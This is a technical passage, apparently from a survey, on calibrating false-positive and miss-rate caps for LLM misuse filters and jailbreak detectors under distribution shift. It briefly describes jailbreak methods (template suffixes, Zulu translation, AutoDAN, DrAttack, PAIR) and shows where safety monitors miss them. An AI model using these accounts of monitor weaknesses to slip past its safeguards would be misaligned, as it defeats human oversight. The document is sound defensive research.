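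Chance is very unlikely to explain why Claude's validation threshold overshot the 1% target by a factor of four. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold with a true false positive rate of 4% would almost never flag 1% or fewer of them. Ties are a more likely cause. A rule that finds the score at the 99th percentile and flags every email with at least that score also flags everything tied with it. The conformal rule counts tied emails as flagged when it sets the threshold, so part of its advantage here may come from how it handles ties.

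Converting the scores to calibrated probabilities didn't help either prompted model, because temperature scaling and isotonic regression only relabel the same few values. Bista and colleagues got finer scores by running GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers and averaging three runs per email, which increased the number of distinct scores from 33 for a single run to 105. This raised the share of phishing and spam caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, with the FPR still at about 0.5%. Breaking ties at random would also bring the FPR closer to the cap, but the same email could then get a different decision each time.

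The same calibration scores can set several thresholds at once. Bista and colleagues send an email to an analyst if its score reaches the top 10% of scores for legitimate emails, send it to a specialist at the top 1%, and block it automatically at the top 0.5%. On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails then get any intervention, and at most 0.5% get blocked.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the split-conformal method from simple errors to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only move in one direction as the threshold rises. The operator picks the most useful threshold for which

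(total loss on the n calibration examples + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 counts the new example at the worst possible loss. If the examples are exchangeable, the new example's expected loss is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a flagged benign prompt and 0 for any other benign prompt, the rule gives the split-conformal threshold again. The expected total cost doesn't meet the condition.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared this average guarantee with a high-probability one. Their monitor reads a conversation as it develops and raises an alarm the first time a safety score drops below a threshold. For the high-probability version, they calculated an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate and chose the most sensitive threshold whose bound was within the limit. Both versions kept false alarms under control on all their datasets,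 but the average guarantee allowed a more sensitive threshold, so it caught more unsafe conversations.

With Llama Guard's scores, however, both versions caught less than 80% of the successful attacks in a set of conversations from Anthropic's testers. With a classifier trained for another dataset, both caught nearly all the harmful answers in that dataset. Calibration can keep a poor classifier's false-positive rate (FPR) within the chosen limit, but it can't make the classifier catch more at that FPR.

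The definition of the loss determines what the cap means. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control for an agent that operates a phone, and counts a loss when the filter lets the agent carry out a harmful action. It describes α = 1% as ensuring that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But the formula divides by all the actions the agent proposes, including those the filter stops. If the filter stops half of them, up to 2% of the actions carried out could be harmful.

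This loss also depends on the base rate, unlike a miss rate. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that stops nothing would meet the 1% limit.

An overall cap can hide a high error rate in a small group. If security questions made up 1% of benign prompts, a filter could block one in ten of them and still have an overall FPR of 0.1%, as long as it blocked no other benign prompts. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem in the requests that AI agents send to other software. It gives each type of field in a request its own threshold and risk budget, and pools the types it can't certify individually. Each budget needs its own sample, so an operator who wanted a 0.1% cap at 95% confidence for each of ten kinds of benign prompt would need at least 2,995 examples of each.

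### Learn-then-Test, and judges that give no score

Some filters have no threshold to adjust, only a list of possible settings in no particular order. For each setting, Learn-then-Test tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the cap. The operator certifies the setting only if they can reject that hypothesis using the calibration data. Each of the N tests is allowed a δ/N chance of a wrong certification, as with a list of candidate thresholds fixed in advance. The operator can then choose any certified setting.

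*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies this to a system that checks a language model's answer claim by claim and rewrites the claims that a guard model flags as unsafe. It certifies settings that keep the risk below 10%, where risk is a guard model's estimated probability that the answer is unsafe. If the guard misclassifies a harmful answer as safe, the certificate counts it as safe too, so the certified risk could be quite different from how often answers are harmful.

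In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) work with prompted models that answer only "block" or "allow". They search for an instruction that lets through as many benign inputs as possible while capping the miss rate.

Their simpler procedure, CPS, has an optimizer write 20 instructions from the training data. It then uses separate certification data to compute an exact binomial upper bound on each instruction's miss rate. The overall 10% chance of failure is split evenly across the 20 bounds, so each can fail with probability 0.5%. Among the instructions whose bound is within the cap, CPS picks the one that lets through the largest number of benign inputs.

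CPS returns nothing if none of the 20 instructions passes, which happened in four of 12 tests on prompt injection, partly because the samples were small. The Deepset dataset, for example, had 149 attacks for certification, so an instruction could miss at most five of them, or 3.4%, and still pass a 10% cap.

The other procedure, CRISP, writes new instructions based on earlier results. For up to 20 rounds, it rewrites a certified instruction to block fewer benign inputs, or an uncertified one to miss fewer attacks. Repeated testing on the same certification data would normally invalidate the bounds. CRISP therefore first calculates a bound from the training data and rejects the instruction if that bound is over the cap. Otherwise it checks the bound against the certification data. It returns only a confirmation to the search if the two agree, and a rounded estimate if they disagree. Each disagreement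 uses up part of a fixed allowance, and the search stops when the allowance runs out.

The table shows the results on test data with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. BIPIA contains attacks hidden in outside text, and Deepset contains attacks in users' own prompts. The other two datasets concern answers that leak a system's confidential instructions or someone's private information. "Passed" is the share of benign inputs let through, or one minus the FPR.

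| Dataset | Cap on misses | CPS: missed | CPS: passed | CRISP: missed | CRISP: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 10% | none certified | none certified | 1% | 78% |
| BIPIA | 20% | none certified | none certified | 14% | 85% |
| BIPIA | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |
| Deepset | 10% | none certified | none certified | 4% | 94% |
| Deepset | 20% | 9% | 99% | 5% | 99% |
| Deepset | 30% | 15% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
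| Leaked instructions | 30% | 21% | 78% | 8% | 60% |
| Private information | 30% | 15% | 97% | 22% | 96% |

Every certified instruction stayed within its cap. Jawad and colleagues also redrew the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP on each draw, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a 20% cap on the miss rate. CRISP found a certified instruction in 49 of the 50 draws, and all 49 had test miss rates within the cap. The average was 9%, well below the cap, so the judge probably flagged more benign inputs than it needed to.

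These caps are much looser than the false-positive budgets above, but meeting them can still mean blocking many benign inputs. The unoptimized instruction missed 38% of BIPIA attacks and blocked 7% of benign inputs. Under the 10% cap, CRISP's instruction missed 1% of attacks but blocked 22% of benign inputs. On traffic with one attack in 10,000, moving from the 10% cap to the 20% cap would block about 70,000 fewer benign inputs per million and miss 13 more attacks. That is about 5,400 fewer wrongly blocked inputs per extra miss, so the looser cap is better only if r is below about 5,400.

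### The cost ratio that a cap implies

The same conversion works for any cap on a score. Under an FPR cap, the best possible rule is to flag a prompt when its likelihood ratio exceeds a constant chosen to meet the cap (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018, *Neyman-Pearson classification*). That constant is the likelihood ratio L at the threshold, so the cap implies a cost ratio of (1 − π)/(πL).

In the running example, a 0.1% cap on the FPR gives a threshold of 3.09. The likelihood ratio there is e^(3 × 3.09 − 4.5), or about 118, so r is 9,999/118, or about 85. The table gives results for other caps, assuming the operator knows both score distributions exactly.

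| Cap | Threshold | FPR | Miss rate | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 1% | 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 840 |
| FPR of 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% | 85 |
| FPR of 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.01% | 76% | 13 |
| Miss rate of 10% | 1.72 | 4.3% | 10% | 5,200 |
| Miss rate of 1% | 0.67 | 25% | 1% | 119,000 |

With a budget of 0.1%, the operator would in effect accept one more missed attack to avoid 85 more wrongly blocked prompts.

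To be confident that the FPR stays under 0.1%, an operator using the umbrella algorithm with 10,000 calibration prompts sets a threshold with an average FPR of 0.05%. This lowers the implied r further, to about 46. The stronger guarantee for benign users therefore lets more attacks through, and an operator who mainly fears misuse should be wary of adding it without also checking the miss rate.

The implied ratio r falls when misuse becomes more common, as it does with fixed weights on the error rates. If the base rate rises tenfold, the 0.1% cap still gives the same threshold, but r drops from 85 to about 8.5.

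### When a cap is the better choice

Tong, Xia and colleagues recommend caps when people can't agree on the costs of errors, or when weighing those costs against each other would be morally unacceptable, as it can be in medicine. The first reason is stronger, because people who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be may still agree that a filter shouldn't block more than one legitimate request in a thousand. Choosing a cap still implicitly weighs one error against the other, which weakens the second reason.

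A false-positive budget also needs less information. The operator doesn't have to know the base rate or have any examples of attacks, and can check the FPR on new benign prompts every week. But the budget doesn't limit misses. If the harmful scores in the running example had a mean of 2 instead of 3, the same 0.1% budget would let through 86% of attacks, and the measured FPR would be unchanged.

Caps are most appropriate when they reflect an actual limit, such as review capacity. Suppose a filter receives a million prompts a day and a team can review about 1,000 flagged ones. Nobody would read the next thousand flags, and the team might miss real attacks among them. A 0.1% cap describes that situation better than a constant cost per false positive, which would treat the second thousand flags the same as the first.

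If the filter blocks prompts automatically, there may be no such limit. In the running example, an operator who believes that r is 1,000 but sets a 0.1% budget would have a total cost of about 54,600 units per million prompts, compared with 34,900 at the best threshold. With that budget, the filter would wrongly block some 10,700 fewer prompts than at the best threshold but miss about 30 more attacks.

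## What the guarantees assume and how much change they can absorb

The caps in the previous section are theorems, so they are only as reliable as their premises. For a cap on the FPR, the argument runs as follows:

1. The operator fixed the classifier before scoring the calibration prompts and has not changed it since.
2. The labels are right, so every prompt in the benign calibration set really is benign.
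3. Future benign prompts are exchangeable with the ones in the calibration set.
4. For claims about cost only, the base rate and the costs of errors are what the operator assumed.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the split-conformal threshold has an average FPR of at most α. If the prompts are also independent draws from one distribution, the umbrella algorithm gives the stronger guarantee that the FPR is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Capping the miss rate requires the same premises to hold for harmful prompts. Showing that a threshold minimizes expected cost requires them to hold for both harmful and benign prompts, and also requires premise 4.

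Operators can usually check whether the classifier has changed, but some changes are easy to overlook. A probe reads the protected model's activations, so fine-tuning that model changes the probe's scores even if the probe itself stays the same. A prompted classifier may change when its provider updates the underlying model. Retraining can also spoil the calibration set. If developers add some of the set's wrongly flagged prompts to the training data and then use the same set to choose a new threshold, that threshold will probably be too low.

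The base rate is much harder to check. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, someone would have to label about 250,000 randomly chosen prompts to find even 25 harmful ones.

### Misuse hidden among the benign prompts

Operators often take their benign calibration prompts from ordinary traffic, which contains some unnoticed misuse. A good classifier gives these hidden attacks high scores, which pushes the threshold up. The effect is small as long as the share of attacks in the sample is much smaller than the false-positive budget. The table shows the effect in the running example with a budget of 0.1%, assuming the operator has enough data to match the budget exactly on the contaminated sample.

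| Harmful share of the "benign" sample | Threshold | True FPR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.09 | 0.100% | 54% |
| 0.01% | 3.10 | 0.095% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 3.24 | 0.060% | 60% |
| 1% | 4.29 | 0.001% | 90% |

In the last row, even a perfect classifier would miss 90% of attacks. Attacks make up 1% of the sample, but the budget allows only 0.1% of the sample to score above the threshold, so at least nine in ten attacks must score below it. This problem matters most for filters that cover common kinds of abuse, because a few per cent of their unlabelled traffic may be harmful.

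The FPR cap is fairly safe even if the calibration data contain some hidden outliers. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that these outliers make the split-conformal threshold more cautious about false alarms whenever, on average, more than a share α of them score above it. If nearly all of them score below it, as attacks written to evade the classifier might, the threshold can be too low. Even then, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that the average error rate is at most α/(1 − ε) when a share ε of the calibration data is arbitrary. With 1% contamination and a 0.1% cap, the average false positive rate would be at most about 0.101%.

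Deleting the highest-scoring prompts to clean the sample is riskier than leaving them in. If the sample was already clean, deleting the top 0.1% and then setting the threshold for a 0.1% budget gives a true FPR of about 0.2%.

Bashari and colleagues compared several ways of removing outliers from calibration data on six image datasets, with a target error rate of 1% and outliers making up 5% of the calibration data. With no cleaning, the error rate was 0.4%, and calibrating on perfectly clean data would have caught almost twice as many outliers. Deleting the top 5% of scores raised the error rate to 3.6%. The best practical method was to have someone label the 50 highest-scoring examples and delete only the real outliers. This caught 1.8 times as many outliers as no cleaning, with an error rate of 0.8%. Their proof that this method is approximately safe only covers labelling a share of the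 sample no larger than the target error rate, or ten prompts out of 10,000 for a 0.1% cap. Labelling more than that did no harm in their experiments.

Another approach is to leave the bad labels in and correct for them. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, adapted the umbrella algorithm in this way. Let a be the share of the "benign" sample that is really harmful, and b the share of the "harmful" sample that is really benign. If the mislabelled prompts are otherwise typical of their true class, then at any threshold

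measured FPR − true FPR = [a/(1 − a − b)] × (share of the "harmful" sample flagged − share of the "benign" sample flagged).

The operator can measure both shares on the right without knowing which labels are wrong. With a = 0.1%, b = 0 and a threshold of 3.09, the running example's filter flags 46.4% of the harmful sample and 0.146% of the "benign" one. Subtracting the correction of about 0.046 percentage points recovers the true FPR of 0.1%.

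For each rank k, the adapted algorithm calculates the upper confidence limit on the measured FPR and subtracts the estimated correction. It then picks the lowest rank at which the result is within the cap. Because the correction is an estimate, the chance of exceeding the cap is no longer guaranteed to be at most δ, though it approaches that bound as the samples grow.

Yao and colleagues tested this on 4,601 emails after corrupting the training labels so that 5% of the emails in each labelled class belonged to the other. They set a 10% cap on the share of legitimate emails flagged, to be met with 90% confidence, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each method. With a random forest classifier, the original umbrella algorithm never exceeded the cap and missed 15.2% of spam. The corrected version exceeded the cap in 8% of runs, within the 10% of runs that 90% confidence allows, and missed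 12.0% of spam.

The operator must supply a and b, and must not overestimate them. When the researchers entered 7% instead of the true 5%, the same classifier exceeded the cap in 24% of runs, compared with 2% when they entered 3%. Even unbiased estimates aren't good enough, because they are often too high by chance. In a simulation with such estimates, about 20% of runs exceeded the cap, when at most 10% should have.

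The assumption about mislabelled prompts is also doubtful for misuse. Attacks mislabelled as benign are probably subtler than the ones reviewers have found, and the classifier may give them lower scores. The correction would then be too large and the threshold too low.

### Which claims survive which changes

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail after deployment. Barber and colleagues measured the effect of this failure using two and a half years of data on electricity transfers between two Australian states. The prediction intervals from a conformal method should have been wrong 10% of the time, but 14.8% were wrong. When they shuffled the records into random order, which makes them exchangeable, the error rate fell to 10.1%. Only the order had changed, so the excess errors came from the order in which the data arrived.

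The effect of a change on a filter depends on which class changes. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification Under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, point out that earlier work on reusing old data under a cap on one class's error rate considered changes only in the other class. Such changes don't affect the capped error rate. If the capped class changes, a classifier that meets the cap on old data may exceed it on new data, and the cap needed on the old data to meet the intended one on new traffic can't be determined from the old data alone.

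The kinds of change relevant to a misuse filter are:

- **Base-rate shift:** misuse becomes more or less common, but the mix of prompts within each class stays the same.
- **Change within one class:** the benign prompts change and the harmful ones don't, or the reverse.
- **Covariate shift:** the mix of prompts changes, but any particular prompt is as likely to be harmful as before.
- **Change of policy:** the prompts stay the same, but the operator changes the definition of harmful.

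The table shows which claims still hold for an unchanged classifier and threshold. "Lost" means only that the old calibration no longer supports the claim. The error rate may still be below the cap, and may even have fallen.

| What changes | FPR cap | Miss cap | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Holds | Holds | Lost |
| Costs of errors | Holds | Holds | Lost |
| Benign prompts | Lost | Holds | Lost |
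| Harmful prompts | Holds | Lost | Lost |
| Mix of prompts (covariate shift) | Lost | Lost | Holds if scores rank prompts by their true probability of harm |
| Policy | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Pure base-rate shifts are probably rare. If misuse becomes ten times as common because one jailbreak has spread, that jailbreak makes up most of the harmful prompts, so the miss rate will change too. Chen and colleagues, whose detector learns only from safe text, list other ways the harmful class changes: kinds of harm that nobody labelled, and subjects that are new to the model. None of these changes affects the FPR, which is one reason an FPR cap is easier to keep than a cap on misses.

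Covariate shift has almost the opposite effect to base-rate shift. Suppose requests to exploit software flaws make up 0.1% of traffic and 1% of them are harmful. The filter flags all of these requests and nothing else, so its FPR is about 0.1%. The company then signs up many security firms, and exploit requests grow to 1% of traffic, with 1% of them still harmful. The FPR rises to about 1%, ten times a 0.1% cap. But if r is 1,000, flagging a request with a 1% chance of being harmful is still the better choice, so the company has no reason to move the threshold.

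This works because the cost rule compares the probability of harm with 1/(1 + r), and neither has changed. But it works only if the score reflects each prompt's own probability of harm. A real classifier may give the same score to an exploit request and to a harmless question about an exploit in the news. If the mix of those two changes, so does the probability of harm at that score, and the old threshold may no longer be the best one.

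A policy change can push an error rate above its cap even if the prompts stay the same. Suppose the operator starts to allow a kind of request that makes up 0.05% of traffic, and the filter still flags all of it. Those flags become false positives, and an FPR of 0.1% rises to about 0.15%. The miss rate changes too, because those requests no longer count among the harmful prompts the filter caught. Their old calibration labels are wrong under the new policy, so the operator has to relabel them before using the calibration set again.

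### Three changes in the running example

In the running example with r = 1,000, the best threshold is 2.27. The table shows what happens if the operator keeps that threshold after each of three changes, along with the new best threshold. Costs are per million prompts, with one false positive as the unit.

| Change | FPR at 2.27 | Miss rate at 2.27 | Cost at 2.27 | Best threshold | Cost at the best threshold |
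|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 23% | 34,900 | 2.27 | 34,900 |
| Misuse becomes ten times as common | 1.2% | 23% | 243,600 | 1.50 | 133,500 |
| Benign scores rise by 0.5 | 3.9% | 23% | 61,800 | 2.67 | 52,100 |
| Harmful scores fall by 1 | 1.2% | 61% | 72,200 | 2.15 | 71,700 |

When misuse becomes ten times as common, both error rates stay the same, so an operator who monitors only those rates would not notice the change. But the filter misses about 232 attacks per million prompts instead of 23. Moving the threshold to 1.50, the new optimum, would reduce the misses to 67 and the total cost by 45%, but it would also flag about 55,000 more benign prompts.

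Benign scores could rise if the new users are mostly nurses and security engineers. The FPR then more than triples, and the best response is the opposite correction, raising the threshold to 2.67. This reduces the FPR to 1.5% but increases the number of missed attacks from 23 to 37. Lowering the FPR further, to its old level, would let through too many attacks because the two classes now overlap more.

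The last row is the most discouraging. If attackers lower their scores by 1, the miss rate rises from 23% to 61% and the total cost doubles, but switching to the best new threshold saves less than 1% of that cost. Almost all of the added cost arises because the classifier now separates the classes less well, which a different threshold can't fix.

The same rise in benign scores increases the FPR by a larger factor when the cap is tight than when it is loose. If the scores are normally distributed, a rise of 0.5 multiplies an FPR of 1.2% by 3.3, an FPR of 0.1% by 4.8 and an FPR of 0.01% by 6.4. The factor is larger for tighter caps because their thresholds are further out in the tail of the distribution.

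### Two bounds on how far an error rate can move

These examples assume a particular change. We can also bound the error rate without knowing what the change is, if its size is limited.

Let P be the old distribution of benign prompts and Q the new one. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

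*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this definition to study people who alter their own data in response to a model. Let A be the event that the filter flags the prompt. The old FPR is P(A) and the new FPR is Q(A), so they differ by at most TV(P, Q). This bound holds for every threshold, so if the old FPR was at most α with 95% confidence, the new one is at most α + TV(P, Q) with at least the same confidence. The same argument applies to the miss rate, with harmful prompts in place of benign ones and A as the event that the filter lets the prompt through.

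A distance of 1% can raise the FPR from 0.1% to 1.1%. Suppose a new coding tool keeps sending the chatbot one harmless template, until the template makes up 1% of benign traffic. The other 99% is unchanged. If the template scores above the threshold, the filter flags it every time and the FPR rises by about one percentage point, but if it scores just below, the FPR hardly changes.

The other bound is multiplicative. Suppose no kind of benign prompt becomes more than B times as likely as before, so that Q(A) ≤ B × P(A) for every event A. Taking A to be the event that the filter flags the prompt again gives

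new FPR ≤ B × old FPR.

With B = 2, a 0.1% FPR can rise to at most 0.2%. This bound works well when familiar kinds of prompt appear in new proportions but the prompts within each kind stay the same. B is then the largest factor by which any kind's share has grown. If security questions grow from 1% to 3% of benign prompts, B is 3 and the FPR is at most 0.3%. The total variation bound could allow an FPR of 2.1%, because the distance could be as large as 2%. The multiplicative bound is useless for the coding tool's template, because the template was almost absent before and its share may have grown a millionfold.

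Barber and colleagues prove more general versions of both bounds for conformal prediction. Their additive bound does not require the calibration examples to share a distribution. It uses the distance between the sequence of scores and the same sequence with the new example and one calibration example swapped, averaged over all such swaps. For independent examples, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the two swapped examples. This would allow a loss of nearly two points where the short proof above allows one. The short proof gives a tighter bound because it assumes that all the calibration prompts come from the same distribution, which is unlikely for a set collected over a year of changing traffic.

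Their multiplicative version is the α/(1 − ε) limit for contaminated calibration data, which is equivalent to setting B = 1/(1 − ε). For example, if no kind of prompt becomes more than twice as likely, the old traffic can be described as half new traffic and half something else. Barber and colleagues recommend the multiplicative form when α is very small, since an additive loss could then be many times α. They also note that if new data bear no resemblance to the old, no method can guarantee its error rate without further assumptions.

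Both bounds are often loose. When benign scores rise by 0.5 in the running example, the total variation distance between the old and new scores is 19.7%. At the threshold of 2.27, the additive bound on the FPR is 20.9%, but the true FPR is 3.9%. The multiplicative bound puts no limit on the FPR, because the ratio of the new density to the old grows without limit as the score rises.

The additive bound can be much tighter if the operator compares scores instead of whole prompts. Any event defined by the scores is also an event defined by the prompts, so the distance between two distributions of scores can't be larger than the distance between the two distributions of prompts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this step in its proof of the additive bound. If half the users switch from English to Spanish, the distribution of prompts changes a lot, but the FPR guarantee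 still holds if the classifier gives both languages the same distribution of scores.

Even the total variation distance between old and new scores counts differences that don't affect how many prompts fall above a threshold. Suppose an update rounds every score in the running example to two decimals. The distance is then 1, its maximum, because the old scores have a continuous distribution, which gives the rounded values a probability of zero. Yet the share of prompts above any threshold changes by at most about 0.2 points. The relevant measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the shares of old and new scores above the same threshold. In *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) prove guarantees for ranked data with a variant that compares the probabilities of intervals. Neither measure is ever larger than the total variation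 distance.

Measuring any of these distances well enough is difficult. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation without knowing the two densities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is easier to estimate, but even with 10,000 new benign scores, the DKW inequality gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. An operator with that many new benign prompts would do better to count how many the filter flags. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical value of such corrections in conformal prediction debatable, because collecting more calibration data doesn't reduce the distance between the old and new distributions.

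The bounds are more useful for planning. An operator who expects that no kind of benign prompt will become more than twice as common can set the threshold for a 0.05% cap and still be under 0.1% after the change. At 95% confidence, this takes at least 5,990 benign prompts instead of 2,995. The lower cap also raises the miss rate in the running example from 54% to 61%, even with unlimited data. An operator can't plan this way with the additive bound, because a total variation distance of 0.1% would account for the entire 0.1% limit.

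### Why unlabelled scores can't settle the matter

Live traffic provides millions of scores but almost no labels. Moving the threshold when the scores change requires no labels, but it can fail, and a thought experiment shows why.

Suppose the filter in the running example has its threshold at 2.27, the best value for r = 1,000. Then 1,000 extra prompts arrive, with scores spread evenly between 2.2 and 2.3, and nothing else changes. The filter flags about 325 of the new prompts and lets 675 through.

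In one scenario, the prompts come from a new jailbreak posted online, and all of them are harmful. The best threshold is now 2.20, just low enough to catch them all. Staying at 2.27 would let through 675 more attacks, at a cost of about 675,000 units.

In the other version, a nursing school has set an assignment about overdoses, and all of the resulting prompts are benign. The best threshold is now 2.30, just high enough to let them all through. Staying at 2.27 would wrongly flag 325 students' questions. The net benefit of raising the threshold is only about 280 units, because doing so also misses about one more attack.

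The scores are identical in the two versions, so any statistic calculated from them is identical too, including the average, the share of prompts flagged and the distance from the calibration scores. A statistical test could detect that something had changed, but no test on the scores could show whether the operator should lower or raise the threshold.

To choose between the two thresholds, the operator needs to know how likely the new prompts are to be misuse. At r = 1,000, lowering the threshold has the smaller expected cost if that chance is more than about 0.12%. The operator might have a rough idea from which accounts sent the prompts or what else happened that day. Otherwise, someone has to read some of the prompts.

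## When calibration prompts differ from real users' prompts

Before a filter goes live, its developers have no prompts from its future users, so they often choose the threshold on a public collection of benign prompts. The cap on the false positive rate then holds only if real users' benign prompts get scores similar to those in the collection. In several recent tests, users' prompts scored higher, and the false positive rate rose to several times its target.

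### A 5% budget that became 27%

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors on four open models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four of the detectors use internal signals from the model they protect. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients (the changes that training on the prompt would make to the model's weights) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's activations align with a direction associated with refusals. A third is an ordinary linear probe.

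The fourth, MTK, comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It uses 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. Benign prompts should stay close to benign neighbours from layer to layer, while jailbreaks tend to start near malicious prompts and move away from them. An anomaly detector trained on benign prompts then gives unusual sequences of these averages a high score. Zhang and colleagues reported that MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 at an FPR of 5%.

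The fifth detector is a simple baseline that looks for stretches of text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly.

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold at the score that 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly exceeded. Dolly is a curated collection of instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks. For MTK on Llama 2, the FPR on other Dolly prompts stayed close to 5%. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, with these FPRs:

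| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed within the budget. It was also the only one of the 20 combinations to stay within 5% on 500 prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. One of the other 19 exceeded 5% by a single prompt, but GradSafe on Mistral reached 28.6%. MTK's result on Mistral implies that the distributions of its scores on Dolly and ToxicChat are at least roughly 22 percentage points apart in total variation.

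Some of the excess could be chance, because 200 prompts is a small sample. Ten of them score above the threshold, and the true FPR of such a threshold averages about 5.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across samples. Measuring the FPR on only 500 test prompts adds about another point of random variation. If Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were exchangeable, the measured FPR would therefore exceed about 9% only one time in 20. Tehabsim and colleagues use this 9% as their bound, and 16 of the 20 results in the table exceed it. About one would be expected to do so by chance, so they also corrected for the number of comparisons, and most of the results still exceeded the bound.

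To check whether the Dolly calibration set was simply too small, they also calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples of the same size. The FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered, not just the number.

Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, so calibrating on them sets the threshold too low. The problem is worse for MTK and the linear probe because their benign reference prompts include 300 from Dolly, which new Dolly prompts closely resemble. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but the remaining Dolly prompts are still similar in style.

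These results don't show that Zhang and colleagues' own figures are wrong. Their main evaluation used benign prompts from ToxicChat and set the threshold using part of the validation data. Tehabsim and colleagues couldn't reproduce that step exactly because the released code doesn't include it.

Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but a threshold set on one collection of real prompts can still flag a very different share of another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. With 10,000 calibration prompts, chance explains only about 0.1 percentage points of the increase.

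In Karne's two samples, English prompts made up 46% of the WildChat prompts and 79% of the LMSYS prompts. The LMSYS sample had also been edited, and 28% of its prompts contained placeholders where someone had removed personal details. Real users don't type those placeholders, so even a collection of genuine prompts can contain text that a live filter never receives.

### What recalibration cost

One remedy is to set the threshold on prompts like those real users send. Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested on 500 others. MTK's FPR fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the budget. But its average detection rate over twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The linear probe's average detection rate fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. Before recalibration, the detectors had caught many of the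 attacks only because their thresholds were loose enough to flag several times as many benign prompts as intended.

Whether recalibration was an improvement depends on the cost ratio r. For MTK on Llama 2, it reduced the FPR by 18.2 points and raised the miss rate by 39.5 points. On traffic with one attack in 10,000, that would mean about 182,000 fewer false positives and about 40 more misses per million prompts, or about 4,600 false positives avoided per extra miss. Recalibrating would therefore be better if r were 1,000, but if r were 10,000, the original threshold would be better even though it exceeded the budget.

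*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes carried over from one language model to another. It tested them on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on other benign prompts produced a higher rate on XSTest. Setting the threshold on half of 250 safe XSTest prompts brought the FPR on the other half to about 5%, averaged over 100 random splits. Every scoring method came close to 5%, as exchangeability guarantees, but the share of unsafe prompts they caught ranged from 6.2% to 86.0%.

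### How a high AUROC can hide near-zero detection

MTK missed some attacks almost completely, which the averages don't show. The table gives some of its results after recalibration. SAA adds a fixed template and a string of odd characters to a harmful request, Zulu translates the request into Zulu, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates. DrAttack splits a request into innocent-looking parts, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request until it works. The last column is calculated from the AUROC, assuming that benign and harmful scores follow two normal curves of equal width, as in the running example.

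| Attack and model | AUROC | Caught | Expected from the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Llama 2 | 0.936 | 76.8% | 71% |
| SAA, Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% | 73% |
| Zulu, Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% | 59% |
| SAA, Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% | 55% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% | 64% |
| DrAttack, Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% | 66% |

On Llama 2, SAA has a slightly higher AUROC than PAIR, yet MTK catches about a seventh as many SAA prompts.

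The AUROC, the chance that a random attack outscores a random benign prompt, counts every benign prompt equally, but the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring ones. Suppose every attack gets the same score, and 94% of benign prompts score below it. The AUROC is then 0.94. But the other 6% score above the attacks, so a threshold with an FPR of 5% has to be above the attacks' score, and the filter catches none of them.

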